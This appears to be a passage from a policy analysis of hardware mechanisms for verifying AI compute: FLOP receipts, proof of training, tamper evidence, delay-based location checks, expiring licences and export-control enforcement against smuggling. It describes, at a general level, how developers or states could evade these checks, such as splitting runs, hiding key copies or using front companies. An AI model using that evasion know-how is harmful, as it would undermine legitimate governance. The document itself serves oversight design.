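A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) makes it harder to aim a trojan at a particular function, because the owner loads the configuration that defines the chip's circuits only after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne note that the owner could choose among many configurations that do the same job. During production, the manufacturer doesn't know which circuits will later check signatures, so it can't easily sabotage that function.

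But an FPGA has fixed parts too, including the circuit that loads the configuration and the connections to the outside. A trojan in those parts could change the configuration after the audit or copy out whatever passes through. An FPGA is also slower and larger than a fixed chip for the same task, and a chip holder who breaks through the enclosure might reprogram it. The owner's freedom to choose a configuration is a problem when the owner is the suspected party, so someone the verifier trusts would have to take part in the choice.

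If three guarantee processors from different manufacturers decided by majority vote, a trojan in one would not be enough to produce a false decision. If each has a 5% chance of containing a trojan, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are bad is 0.7%. But one bad processor is enough to leak secrets that all three can read, and the chance that at least one is bad is 14%, nearly three times the risk with a single processor. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using several suppliers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. The circuit that counts the votes needs checking too, though it can be tiny.

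Two rivals might do better with two processors, one from each side, that must both sign every certificate. A false certificate would require a trojan in the verifier's own processor or the theft of its key. Neither side would need to trust the other's factory to believe the certificates, although either could block them. The chip holder would still worry about leaks, since a processor made by its rival would sit next to its most valuable models. The holder would have to control all of that processor's outgoing messages and keep them short and predictable.

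### Adding up the receipts

A verifier who is fully satisfied with the chip still has to decide what its signed statements prove. For example, ordinary bookkeeping can't establish that a model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, because a developer could report that 80% of a data centre is serving customers while using all of it for one training run. The receipts that guarantee processors attach to data are harder to fake, since they record which chips could have influenced a result and how much each had computed.

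Receipts remain useful after the data leaves the cluster. Suppose a developer has two partly trained networks and wants to combine them. To keep the numbers simple, let each entry stand for a group of chips:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 0 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Second network | 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Combined | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |

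Adding the two totals would give 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly put the combined model over the limit. The detailed receipts show that group B's first 3 × 10^25 operations are included in both totals, so the guarantee processors count them once. They can then certify that the model is below 10^26 without showing the receipts to the verifier.

The count can miss some computation. Each chip's count starts at zero in a new session, so the owner first has to switch the chip off long enough for its memory to lose its contents. Otherwise, old results could carry over without a receipt. A chip that sends a long stream of data may also keep computing after it has sent the receipt, and this later work could affect the end of the stream. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeds it.

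They also mention a gap in the procedure. Suppose ten chips each run one attempt at a problem, and only the chip that succeeds passes on its solution as training data. The other nine send nothing, so the receipt omits their work, even though the developer needed all ten attempts to get a solution. This gap may matter more as developers rely more on models to generate their own training data.

### Where the numbers come from

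The receipts add up figures that each guarantee processor records for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that the processor can record these figures, and they suggest reading the accelerator's built-in counters, scanning the code it runs, or estimating the figures from its power use. The counters are part of the accelerator, which nobody has audited, and power use gives only an approximate figure.

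Recomputing a random sample of results would expose an accelerator that returns false ones. Petrie and Aarne assume roughly ten large operations per second on each accelerator, or 864,000 a day. If the guarantee processor can repeat one in 192, it makes 4,500 checks a day. An accelerator that falsifies one operation in a thousand would then have a 99% chance of being caught within a day, provided the choice of operations to check is unpredictable. But recomputation only tests the operations that the accelerator declares, so it doesn't reveal undeclared operations performed in between.

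A crude upper limit avoids this problem. Suppose an accelerator can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second. Then 16,000 of them can perform at most 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 54 days, whatever the workload. A verifier who can confirm the number of chips and the dates can tell that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without looking inside the chips. With 100,000 accelerators, the limit passes 10^26 FLOP after 12 days, so a large developer would need finer measurements to prove that it had used most of its capacity for something else.

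### Proof of training

A FLOP count shows only how many operations the chips ran. Proof of training is a record that lets someone else confirm how a developer produced a particular model, including the code and data used. It could support claims that a FLOP count can't, such as that the developer did not use a forbidden training method.

Petrie and Aarne describe a version that originated with the researcher Yonadav Shavit. At random moments, the system takes a snapshot of the accelerator's memory and stores its hash, a short fingerprint, in secure hardware. Later, the developer gives an auditor the full snapshots, together with the code and data that should lead from each one to the next. The auditor checks the snapshots against the stored hashes and can repeat parts of the calculation. The developer can't invent a different history afterwards, because the invented snapshots wouldn't match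 the stored hashes.

The drawback is that the auditor sees nearly everything. Skilled engineers may also need a long time to rule out that a workload was disguised to look innocent. Developers might accept audits that are delayed until their secrets have lost their value, or records that stay sealed unless there is an accident. Neither option lets a rival state quickly confirm that a current training run follows the rules.

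Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on signed training records in April 2025. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's main processor and accelerator sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data it loads later. This needs no new hardware, but it relies on confidential computing, so after the attacks of 2025 a verifier can't safely accept such a record from a chip holder with physical access to the server.

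Automated checks could keep the details private. A guarantee processor might look for patterns typical of forbidden training, or run a language model locally to review the logs. Petrie and Aarne expect some false alarms, and a cheater who knows the test can keep adjusting a workload until it passes. Keeping the test secret would prevent this, but rival states are unlikely to accept a secret test. Storing the logs and re-examining them later with better tools would partly address the problem, because a cheater could never be sure of having escaped detection.

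The most ambitious proposal is to log every operation and every transfer of data, producing a complete map of how the model was produced. Petrie and Aarne estimated that each accelerator would generate about 10 kilobytes of log per second. That is 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 accelerators. For a million it is 10 gigabytes per second, more than a single solid-state drive can write, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves. They thought that basic checks on the finished map, such as counting FLOP, would take about 4 person-years to develop, and more sophisticated ones at least 10. They called this kind of logging the most significant breakthrough the field could make, but said it still needed substantial research. Designs for proof of training are fairly mature if the auditor may see everything, but private proof of training for large clusters was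 still a research plan in 2025.

### What perfect chips would still miss

Even if every chip works as specified, every receipt is correct and the proof of training is complete, a developer could mislead the verifier by moving the important computation somewhere the receipts don't cover.

Training data is one such place. A developer can train a large model, have it write billions of pages of solved problems, and train a smaller model on them in a second cluster. If the text enters that cluster as ordinary outside data, the receipt counts none of the computation that produced it. Petrie and Aarne propose audits and delays, supported by a hash of all incoming data. An auditor could match the hash to data that people had written, and a public blockchain could prove the data's age. But auditors can check only samples, and text from the internet already includes much writing by AI models whose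 training nobody counted. A certificate of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers only the computation done after the data came in.

A developer could also divide the system itself. An extreme case is to train several networks separately and then divide questions among them, because the networks never need to communicate during training. If all of them later ran on guaranteeable chips, the processors could perhaps combine the receipts when the networks worked together. The developer could prevent this by using an ordinary computer to route the questions.

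In conventional training, all accelerators exchange results at every step. Low-communication training lets groups of accelerators work alone for many steps between exchanges. Two groups could pose as unrelated projects, each below the cap, and pass updates to each other as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a few seconds of delay might hinder projects that secretly work in parallel, but the effect depends on how often the groups communicate. If a training step takes 5 seconds and every step needs an exchange, a 10-second delay triples the training time. If the groups exchange updates once an hour, the same delay adds 0.3%.

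Limiting the volume of unexplained data would work better, but it would also affect honest users. An update for a model with 100 billion parameters is 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte per day, one exchange would take 100 days, or one day if the developer can compress the update a hundredfold. A service that answers a million questions a day, each 1,000 characters long, also takes in a gigabyte a day, so a limit that permits the service would also permit the daily exchange. Separate limits for clusters that train models and clusters that serve customers might help, since training rarely needs fresh messages from outside, but someone would then have to verify which clusters are doing which.

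Finally, the developer can use chips that have no guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues say that the devices could prove that no model above a given size has ever been trained on a particular set of chips. The proof would cover only those chips, which is a severe restriction. A model's receipts may be enough to support the claim that it took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, but the claim that the developer has trained no model above 10^26 FLOP covers every chip it owns, and no number of correctly working chips can prove that there are no others.

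Old chips' share of computing power will fall only slowly. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months. If every new accelerator had a guarantee processor from today, the share without one would fall to 50% after ten months and 12.5% after thirty. But apart from breakdowns, the old accelerators could still do as much as before, so a stock large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run today would still be large enough in thirty months. Until those chips wear out, checking a claim about everything a developer has trained will require a reliable count of them and some other way to find out what they are doing.

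## What makes one context of use more demanding than another

No chip can close all these gaps, but many verifiers don't need it to. A company that rents accelerators to run its own model loses nothing if other people own chips with no guarantee processor. A state that relies on a rival's promise not to train a large model could lose a great deal. Six facts about a context of use largely determine how good the chip has to be:

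| Fact | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip | A company with assets in the verifier's country | A rival state |
| The holder's resources | A few engineers | A national laboratory |
| Inspection | Any chip, at short notice | None |
| Chips needed for a violation | Thousands | One |
| Time available to catch it | Months | Minutes |
| Harm | Money can make up for it | Nobody can undo it |

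A context of use is also more demanding if the verifier distrusts the chip's maker. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences against sabotage during design and manufacture and finds that no single technique protects well enough, so a buyer who suspects the factory has to combine several.

### Three degrees of hostility

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sorts contexts by how much attackers would spend and how much they fear discovery. O’Gara and colleagues repeat its definitions:

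- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered".
- In a covertly adversarial context, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery.
- In an openly adversarial context, attackers will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

An adversary here is anyone who tries to get around the chip's rules, including an otherwise respectable company that wants to avoid a regulation.

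CNAS says that the necessary defences depend on the context, and proposes building them in stages. Firmware updates could come first, as an extra precaution for chips that a country already plans to export. Tamper-evident devices would come next, and might be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

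These stages match the three contexts fairly well. Secure boot and regular updates may be enough against someone who won't spend much. A covert attacker will pay for a physical attack but fears being caught, so tamper evidence combined with inspections can deter them. An open attacker doesn't care about leaving evidence, so the chip has to keep them out or destroy itself. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and wanted the chips tested in easier settings before anyone relied on them in harder ones.

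### Twenty mechanisms and four scenarios

Ansari starts from the engineering. The taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor the use of computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Many need no new hardware. Ansari gives each a readiness grade, and a mechanism with several versions can appear under more than one:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
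|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable: products or working prototypes exist | Cloud providers' records; workload classification; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusal of cloud service; export controls; compute licensing based on reports |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Classification that resists evasion; checks on customers' identity; location tracking by software; chip registry | Attestation with commercial hardware | Networking limits outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
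| Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip | Attestation of training workloads; proof of training; flexHEG certificates; attestation that resists states | Off-switches in hardware; remote disabling; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative: a concept only | None | Joint authorisation of training runs by several parties | Networking limits inside the chip; remote disabling that states would accept |

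Ansari then judges how well each mechanism suits four scenarios. The best mechanisms for domestic regulation are cloud records, identity checks, workload classification, workload attestation and compute licensing. An agreement between two states would rely on location tracking, attestation, export controls and controls on chipmaking. A treaty among many states, with its own verification body, needs on-chip FLOP counting, proof of training, flexHEG certificates, off-switches, inspections and supply chain controls. Industry self-regulation can use only what a firm can adopt alone, such as its own cloud records, attestation, internal limits on training and the power to refuse customers.

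Ansari's main finding, that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, is true of the chips but less so of verification as a whole. Four of the six core treaty mechanisms still require R&D, but physical inspection is usable now and supply chain controls are at least partly in place. Ansari also seems slightly too optimistic about the domestic scenario, describing its five main mechanisms as deployable or near-term but grading workload attestation as requiring R&D. The grades are one author's reading of the public literature, and classified work may be further ahead.

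The immaturity matters more because time may be short. Governments can require new features in accelerators fairly easily while only a few firms can make the chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this advantage erodes by about 2032 as other countries build factories and training spreads over many sites; in the optimistic one, it lasts until about 2036. The CNAS estimate for development, plus four years for deployment, comes to 5.5 to 8 years. If work had started in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034, so only the fastest schedule would be quick enough in the pessimistic scenario.

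### The case for a tamper-evident standard

Ansari also divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly attack through software, for instance by changing firmware or disguising a workload, and properly enforced secure boot can stop much of this. Well-resourced non-state groups can also extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt its checks with brief changes in voltage. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors in each of Petrie's security blocks leave enough room for defences against these attacks. States can rewire, probe and reverse-engineer chips in laboratories, and may be able to plant a trojan during manufacturing.

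The proposed standard for commercial and non-state attackers is that breaking the rules should cost more than obeying them. An attack by a state should leave evidence that someone can find later by inspecting devices, cutting chips open or comparing stocks with a registry. Ansari takes this standard for states from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material but does not make cheating physically impossible. It is much less strict than the standard in the 2024 flexHEG memo, which allowed no technically viable bypass.

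The argument depends on the claim that a state's physical attacks don't scale, because editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. This is reasonable if the state needs thousands of unrestricted chips, but it fails if the state needs only one signing key to forge certificates, or if its laboratory work on one chip reveals a firmware flaw it can exploit on all of them. The standard also misses what Ansari sees as the more serious threat from states, a trojan already in the chip when it leaves the factory. Such a trojan breaks no seal, so tamper evidence can't reveal it.

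Even tamper evidence would take work to add to an AI accelerator because of its cooling and cabling. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more research to increase confidence in tamper evidence.

### Where the two mappings agree

The Ansari and CNAS mappings both set the highest requirements for chips held by a determined rival, and both accept tamper evidence where inspectors have access. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ansari cites CNAS for the timetable and for part of the argument about tamper evidence.

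Ansari's tiers and the CNAS contexts differ on what makes an attacker dangerous. Ansari's tiers depend mainly on resources, so they don't separate a state that cheats in secret from one that cheats openly. The CNAS contexts do, which matters because a state can switch suddenly from secret to open cheating. A state inside a treaty may hide its violations for years, then withdraw and expel the inspectors. Tamper evidence then no longer restrains it, even though its chips haven't changed. A verifier therefore has to choose a chip for the most hostile context the chip might face during its working life.

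The attacker's identity can matter less than how many chips a violation needs, how quickly someone must catch it and whether its harm is permanent. The CNAS contexts don't reflect any of these three factors. Ansari's tiers and scenarios touch on the number of chips in the argument about scale, but they don't sort contexts by the other two.

### When a broken seal is enough

Tamper evidence works by making cheating a bad bet. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a violation, *L* the penalty, and *G* what the cheater gains even if someone catches them later. Tamper evidence is enough when

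*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a company with 10,000 accelerators would gain $40 million from hiding a training run from its regulator, but would have to open 1,000 of them (all the figures are invented). Inspectors examine 30 accelerators at random and recognise a broken seal 80% of the time. Each inspection then has an 8% chance of exposing the company, and the chance that at least one of the 30 exposes it is 1 − 0.92^30, or 92%. With a fine of $100 million, the expected penalty is $92 million, more than twice the gain. Any fine above about $44 million would make the expected penalty larger than the gain.

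If the company can open a single chip, copy its key and sign a false report, the chance of catching it falls to 0.24% and the expected penalty falls to about $240,000. To deter this, the fine would have to be around $17 billion, which might exceed what the company could pay. It would be cheaper to let only 20 designated chips sign reports and to inspect all 20, which raises the chance of detection to 80%. Another chip that the company had opened might still send false figures to the signing chips, so the regulator would need some independent check on those figures.

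The condition also explains the three CNAS contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, the penalty is large compared with the gain, so even mediocre inspections deter. In a covertly adversarial context, the gain is large enough that inspections have to be good. In an openly adversarial context, the attacker loses almost nothing if discovered, so *L* is close to zero and improving *p* does not deter.

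Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of its chance of getting caught, which may be wrong. If managers think their technicians can repair a seal perfectly, they may cheat and get caught, leaving the regulator with a violation even though its deterrence calculation was correct.

### When one violation is too many

The deterrence condition compares the penalty with the cheater's gain and ignores the harm to everyone else. Even if deterrence leaves each chip holder with only a 1% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance of at least one violation among 20 holders over five years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A regulator could accept that risk if each violation did $50 million of damage and the fine covered it, but no fine could repair the damage if one hidden training run produced a model that helped someone release a biological weapon.

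If a violation would cause irreversible harm, someone must be able to stop it before it is complete. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 50 days. If inspectors come once a year, a company that opens its chips the day after a visit could finish seven such runs before the next visit. If inspectors come every 30 days and find a broken seal on their first visit after the chips are opened, the authorities have at least 20 days to shut the run down. Once the run finishes, the developer can copy the weights to places no inspector knows about.

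The inspectors also have to find the seal on that visit. In the example they had a 92% chance of finding it, which leaves an 8% chance that the run finishes before they come back. Monthly visits would probably be enough to deter a company, but a verifier who cannot tolerate one failure needs a chip that can stop the run on its own. For that verifier, how well the chip responds to tampering matters more than the size of the fine.

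Punishment may also become impossible after the violation. A state that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive military advantage may expect to escape any penalty.

### Guarantees that companies already sell

Some companies already rely on hardware in their customers' hands. CNAS notes that iPhones refuse unauthorised apps and that some video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. O'Gara and colleagues describe Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own.

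In all three cases, as with a guaranteeable chip, the person who holds the device is the potential attacker, but a failure does little harm. A cheat may spoil a game. If a customer avoids a licence fee of, say, $500, the manufacturer loses that amount and can fix the flaw in the next version. The protection only has to make cheating more trouble than it is worth to most people.

AI chips could have similar commercial rules. Nvidia's gaming chips are cheaper than its data centre accelerators, and O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A limit on how many gaming chips can work together would protect sales of the accelerators. Nvidia would hardly need the limit to withstand attacks by states, unless someone sold all its customers a cheap method of removing it.

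### A cloud customer with a secret model

A cloud customer who runs a valuable model on rented accelerators faces two kinds of attacker at the cloud provider. The company is minimally adversarial, since a proven theft would drive away its other customers. A technician who wants to sell the model is covertly adversarial, and needs only a few minutes alone with one server. The theft is irreversible because nobody can recall a copied file, so a context like this one can be easy in most respects and still leave little room for failure.

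Existing hardware gives customers useful protection against software attacks. With an H100's confidential computing, the customer can keep the model encrypted and hand over the key only after checking the attestation. Ansari considers this suitable for jobs on a single accelerator, because the technology did not yet cover several working together. That judgement relies on a 2024 source, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has since extended encryption to the connections between 72 accelerators.

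The customer depends mostly on the provider's locks, cameras and background checks for protection against the technician. CNAS notes that commercial security features are not normally built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The 2025 attacks on the processors that host these accelerators cost less than $1,000. A tamper-responsive enclosure would suit this context well because it would only have to erase the keys, so a false alarm would interrupt the customer's work without destroying an accelerator.

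The chip's users also have the strongest reason to pay for better security in this context. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that leading AI developers have called for higher standards of physical security and confidential computing to protect their models. Much of the research into these protections would also apply to chips that enforce rules, although the developer would then be one of the potential attackers.

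### A developer reporting to its own government

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order required reports above 10^26 FLOP until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Both rules depended on developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical method of checking those figures in either jurisdiction, or in Britain, where developers submit their models for testing voluntarily.

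O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter on the chip that could count clock cycles or another measure of activity. The chip would sign the total so that the government can check where it came from. An H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use, network traffic and power. Ansari calls adapting them the cheapest option but also the weakest, because engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. The adapted counters would be suitable where the data centre's operator cooperates.

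A government can compare these figures with other records. Cloud providers already know which accelerators a customer used, for how long and how they were connected, because they need this for billing. Electricity bills give a rough upper limit on how much computation a site performed. If an accelerator performs at most 10^15 FLOP per second on 700 watts, 10^26 FLOP takes at least 19 gigawatt-hours, so a site that used less electricity cannot have performed that much computation with such chips. This test is only useful for small sites, since a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses 19 gigawatt-hours in about eight days.

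Software can also try to recognise training from a machine's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, although nobody had systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Even without deception, most of the jobs such a classifier flags can be false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs, along with about 50 other jobs. That is accurate enough for deciding which customers to question, but not for fining them.

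The most obvious way to cheat is to split a training run between providers, much as money launderers split payments to stay below a reporting limit. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the training run as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Better chips in each data centre would not reveal this unless the providers shared their records or the chips' receipts stayed with the data as it moved between providers.

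A government can tolerate these weaknesses in ordinary reporting because it can search offices, question employees and fine the company. It can still punish a false report discovered two years later. The company may be more worried about the government. In the 1990s, America's National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for officials, and CNAS cites it as a warning. The government would learn much less about a developer's methods from a signed total than from a full log, which is another reason to start with simple counters.

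The context becomes much more demanding if the government wants to prevent a dangerous training run, even with the same holder, inspectors and law. Discovering the run two years later would be too late, so the chip itself has to enforce the limit. Ansari notes that nobody had built either flexHEG or the embedded off-switch and tested it against physical attacks.

### From paid features to treaties

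Export controls and treaties are demanding contexts because the verifier may be unable to inspect or punish the people who hold the chips. An off-switch in existing firmware would be the quickest option to deploy against unauthorised buyers, but Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that flexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that verification inside the chip faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in that setting, and suggests cameras and other physical monitoring as a partial answer. Chips with built-in guarantees would therefore be most valuable in the contexts where there is the least evidence that the guarantees would hold.

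| Context | What makes it easier or harder | Required properties | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer selling paid features | Small, reversible losses | Signed firmware and licences | In commercial use |
| Cloud customer protecting a model | Provider has a reputation to lose, but one theft is irreversible | Isolation, attestation, and keys that the chip erases if someone opens it | Products protect against many software attacks; physical protection depends mainly on the provider's site |
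| Developer reporting to its own government | Inspections and fines are possible; late discovery is tolerable | Signed counters, tamper evidence, and records to compare them with | Counters and billing records exist; nobody has shown that they resist determined cheating |
| Government preventing a dangerous run at home | Inspections are possible, but late discovery is useless | Enforcement on the chip and a reliable tamper response | Designs only; no tests against physical attack |
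| Export controls | Buyer may hide or resell the chips; inspections are difficult | Location checks or expiring licences, with keys that the buyer can't extract | Ansari grades location checks by software as near-term; off-switches in firmware may not survive physical attack |
| Treaty between rival states | State resources, possible withdrawal, suspicion of the factory, and perhaps irreversible harm | Tamper evidence with inspections at the least; a destructive response if a state might cheat openly; chips that both sides can check | Inspections are possible now; the security of the chips against states is unproven |

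## Export controls and chips held by untrusted buyers

A government that restricts chip exports wants its limits to remain effective on hardware it can no longer monitor. The buyer may be an honest cloud company in Malaysia or a front company that will send the servers on to China. The American controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do these things.

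Export controls are harder to enforce through chips than domestic regulation, but easier than a treaty. A reseller in Singapore has customers, bank accounts and future deliveries to lose, so it resembles the covert attacker in the CNAS scheme, who fears being caught. Once the chips reach a country that shields their holder from American courts, the holder has little reason to fear discovery, and only the hardware can restrain it. The problem is still easier than enforcing a treaty because smuggling matters mainly when it involves thousands of chips, and the seller's government can cut off further supplies even if it learns of the smuggling a few weeks late.

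CNAS (2024) proposed using that leverage to encourage better hardware. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls, would define a set of security features and exempt chips that had them from new restrictions. RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, January 2024) had already examined technical features that might justify exempting chips from the controls, including licences that expire and limits on which chips can work together. Most later proposals add a check on the chip's location.

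### Measuring distance by delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The verifier's server sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server measures the time *t* until the signature arrives. The signal has travelled there and back in that time, so

distance ≤ signal speed × *t* / 2.

If a chip replies after 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2, or 1,500 kilometres, away. Light in optical fibre travels at only about 200,000 km/s, which would lower the limit to 1,000 kilometres. A cautious verifier uses the higher speed, because a cheat might send the signal by radio.

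Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, which means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip can't be in Hainan or mainland China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia. If the server were in Hanoi, the same reply would prove very little, since much of southern China is within 1,500 kilometres. The verifier therefore needs servers close to the approved data centres and far from forbidden territory.

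Timing a chip's reply gives a maximum distance to the chip, because the holder can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A reply after 40 milliseconds means only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, and a congested network could explain the delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that someone has smuggled it. Repeated failures are still a reason to send an inspector.

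The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing normally takes 4 milliseconds, the verifier could subtract that and lower the limit from 1,500 kilometres to 900. That would be less safe, though, because a cheat who found a way to sign in 1 millisecond could place the chip up to 450 kilometres outside the new limit.

Even a fast reply proves only that something with the chip's private key is nearby. A smuggler who copies the key can leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for an accelerator in Shenzhen. Forwarding the messages to Shenzhen without copying the key wouldn't work, because the extra distance would delay the reply. The check is therefore only as secure as the key, and the forged attestations of 2025 suggest that an owner may be able to get around the key's protection cheaply.

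A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Chinese developers have rented restricted accelerators in other countries' data centres, and those chips would pass every location check.

### Licences that run out

In offline licensing, an authority such as the seller's government issues the same kind of expiring licence that flexHEG uses. This suits smuggled chips because, as Petrie notes, nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip in an unknown place.

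Manufacturers may be able to add a licence check to chips already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support one within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. The chips would have to reject unsigned firmware and older signed versions that lack the check. They would also need protected memory, so that the holder couldn't reset the record of how much of the licence remains.

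The longer the licence, the more computing a smuggler gets from chips stolen just after a renewal. If each accelerator performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 10,000 of them could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, close to the 10^26 cap in the earlier example. With 30-day licences the maximum is 2.6 × 10^25, and with weekly ones it is 6 × 10^24. Petrie suggests making licences last long enough, perhaps days, to restore a broken connection by other means, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

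A licence alone doesn't keep a chip in the right country. A front company in Malaysia could collect licence requests from chips smuggled into China, submit them as its own and send the licences back. The authority could prevent this by renewing a licence only after the chip passes a location check. A failed check alone is only grounds for suspicion, but under this rule it would also stop the chip from working.

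### Limits on working together

Networking limits would let a buyer use accelerators in small groups but not combine thousands of them to train a large model. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets and restricting the bandwidth between each set and everything outside it. Chips within a set could still exchange data quickly.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, so one full exchange of updates is 200 gigabytes. The exchange takes about 0.2 seconds within a set of chips, at the H100's 900 gigabytes per second, but 200 seconds between sets if their connection is limited to 1 gigabyte per second. If every 5-second training step needs an exchange between sets, training becomes about 40 times slower.

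A developer could respond with low-communication training. With one exchange of updates every 500 steps, the same bottleneck adds only 8% to training time, although the model may need more steps to reach the same quality. Lowering the limit to 10 megabytes per second would make each exchange take more than five hours, but compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut that to 200 seconds. Networking limits would have to be very tight to stop a determined developer, and some of these evasions require no tampering.

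### How much protection the three mechanisms need

| Mechanism | Easy ways around it | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Copy the key and leave it with a decoy | A key that the holder can't extract, and visits to chips that stop replying |
| Expiring licence | Remove the check, or obtain licences through a front company | Signed firmware that can't go back to an old version; renewal tied to location or inspection |
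| Networking limit | Remove the limit, or train with few exchanges | Signed firmware, and a limit low enough to hinder training with few exchanges |

These protections might stop a reseller with no hardware laboratory. To withstand a state, an expiring licence or a networking limit would also need an enclosure that destroys the chip if tampered with, or embedded off-switches that are impractical to disable one by one.

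The RAND paper noted that the H100's counters could enforce a licence if engineers added logic to set a maximum. This is a weak safeguard for a chip held by an adversary, who could presumably reset the counters after taking over the firmware. The 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues says that such mechanisms need protection against tampering, potentially by state-level attackers. An export rule that assumes the chip will stay with a friendly buyer therefore requires too little hardware security, since the chips that matter most are those that have already left that buyer.

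### What is known about smuggling

According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, American prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the defendants in a case that month included a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. These are accusations that a court may reject. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had played down the risk of smuggling in May 2025. Fortune quoted him as saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would carry one off in a backpack, and that buyers monitor themselves carefully. But smugglers can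 ship heavy systems by freight with false papers.

The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If all the money went on accelerators at $30,000 each, eight purchases of $100 million would buy roughly 27,000, well above the 16,000 that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

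CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions a larger but less reliable figure, based on analysts' estimates that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. Nvidia designed such chips to be legal to sell to China, and for long periods it sold them there, so the figure can't be read as a count of smuggled restricted chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how hard it can be to act on suspicion. Commerce agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, only in November 2026. Reliable location records might have shortened such an investigation,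 though they wouldn't have shown who was renting the chips.

### American policy at the end of 2026

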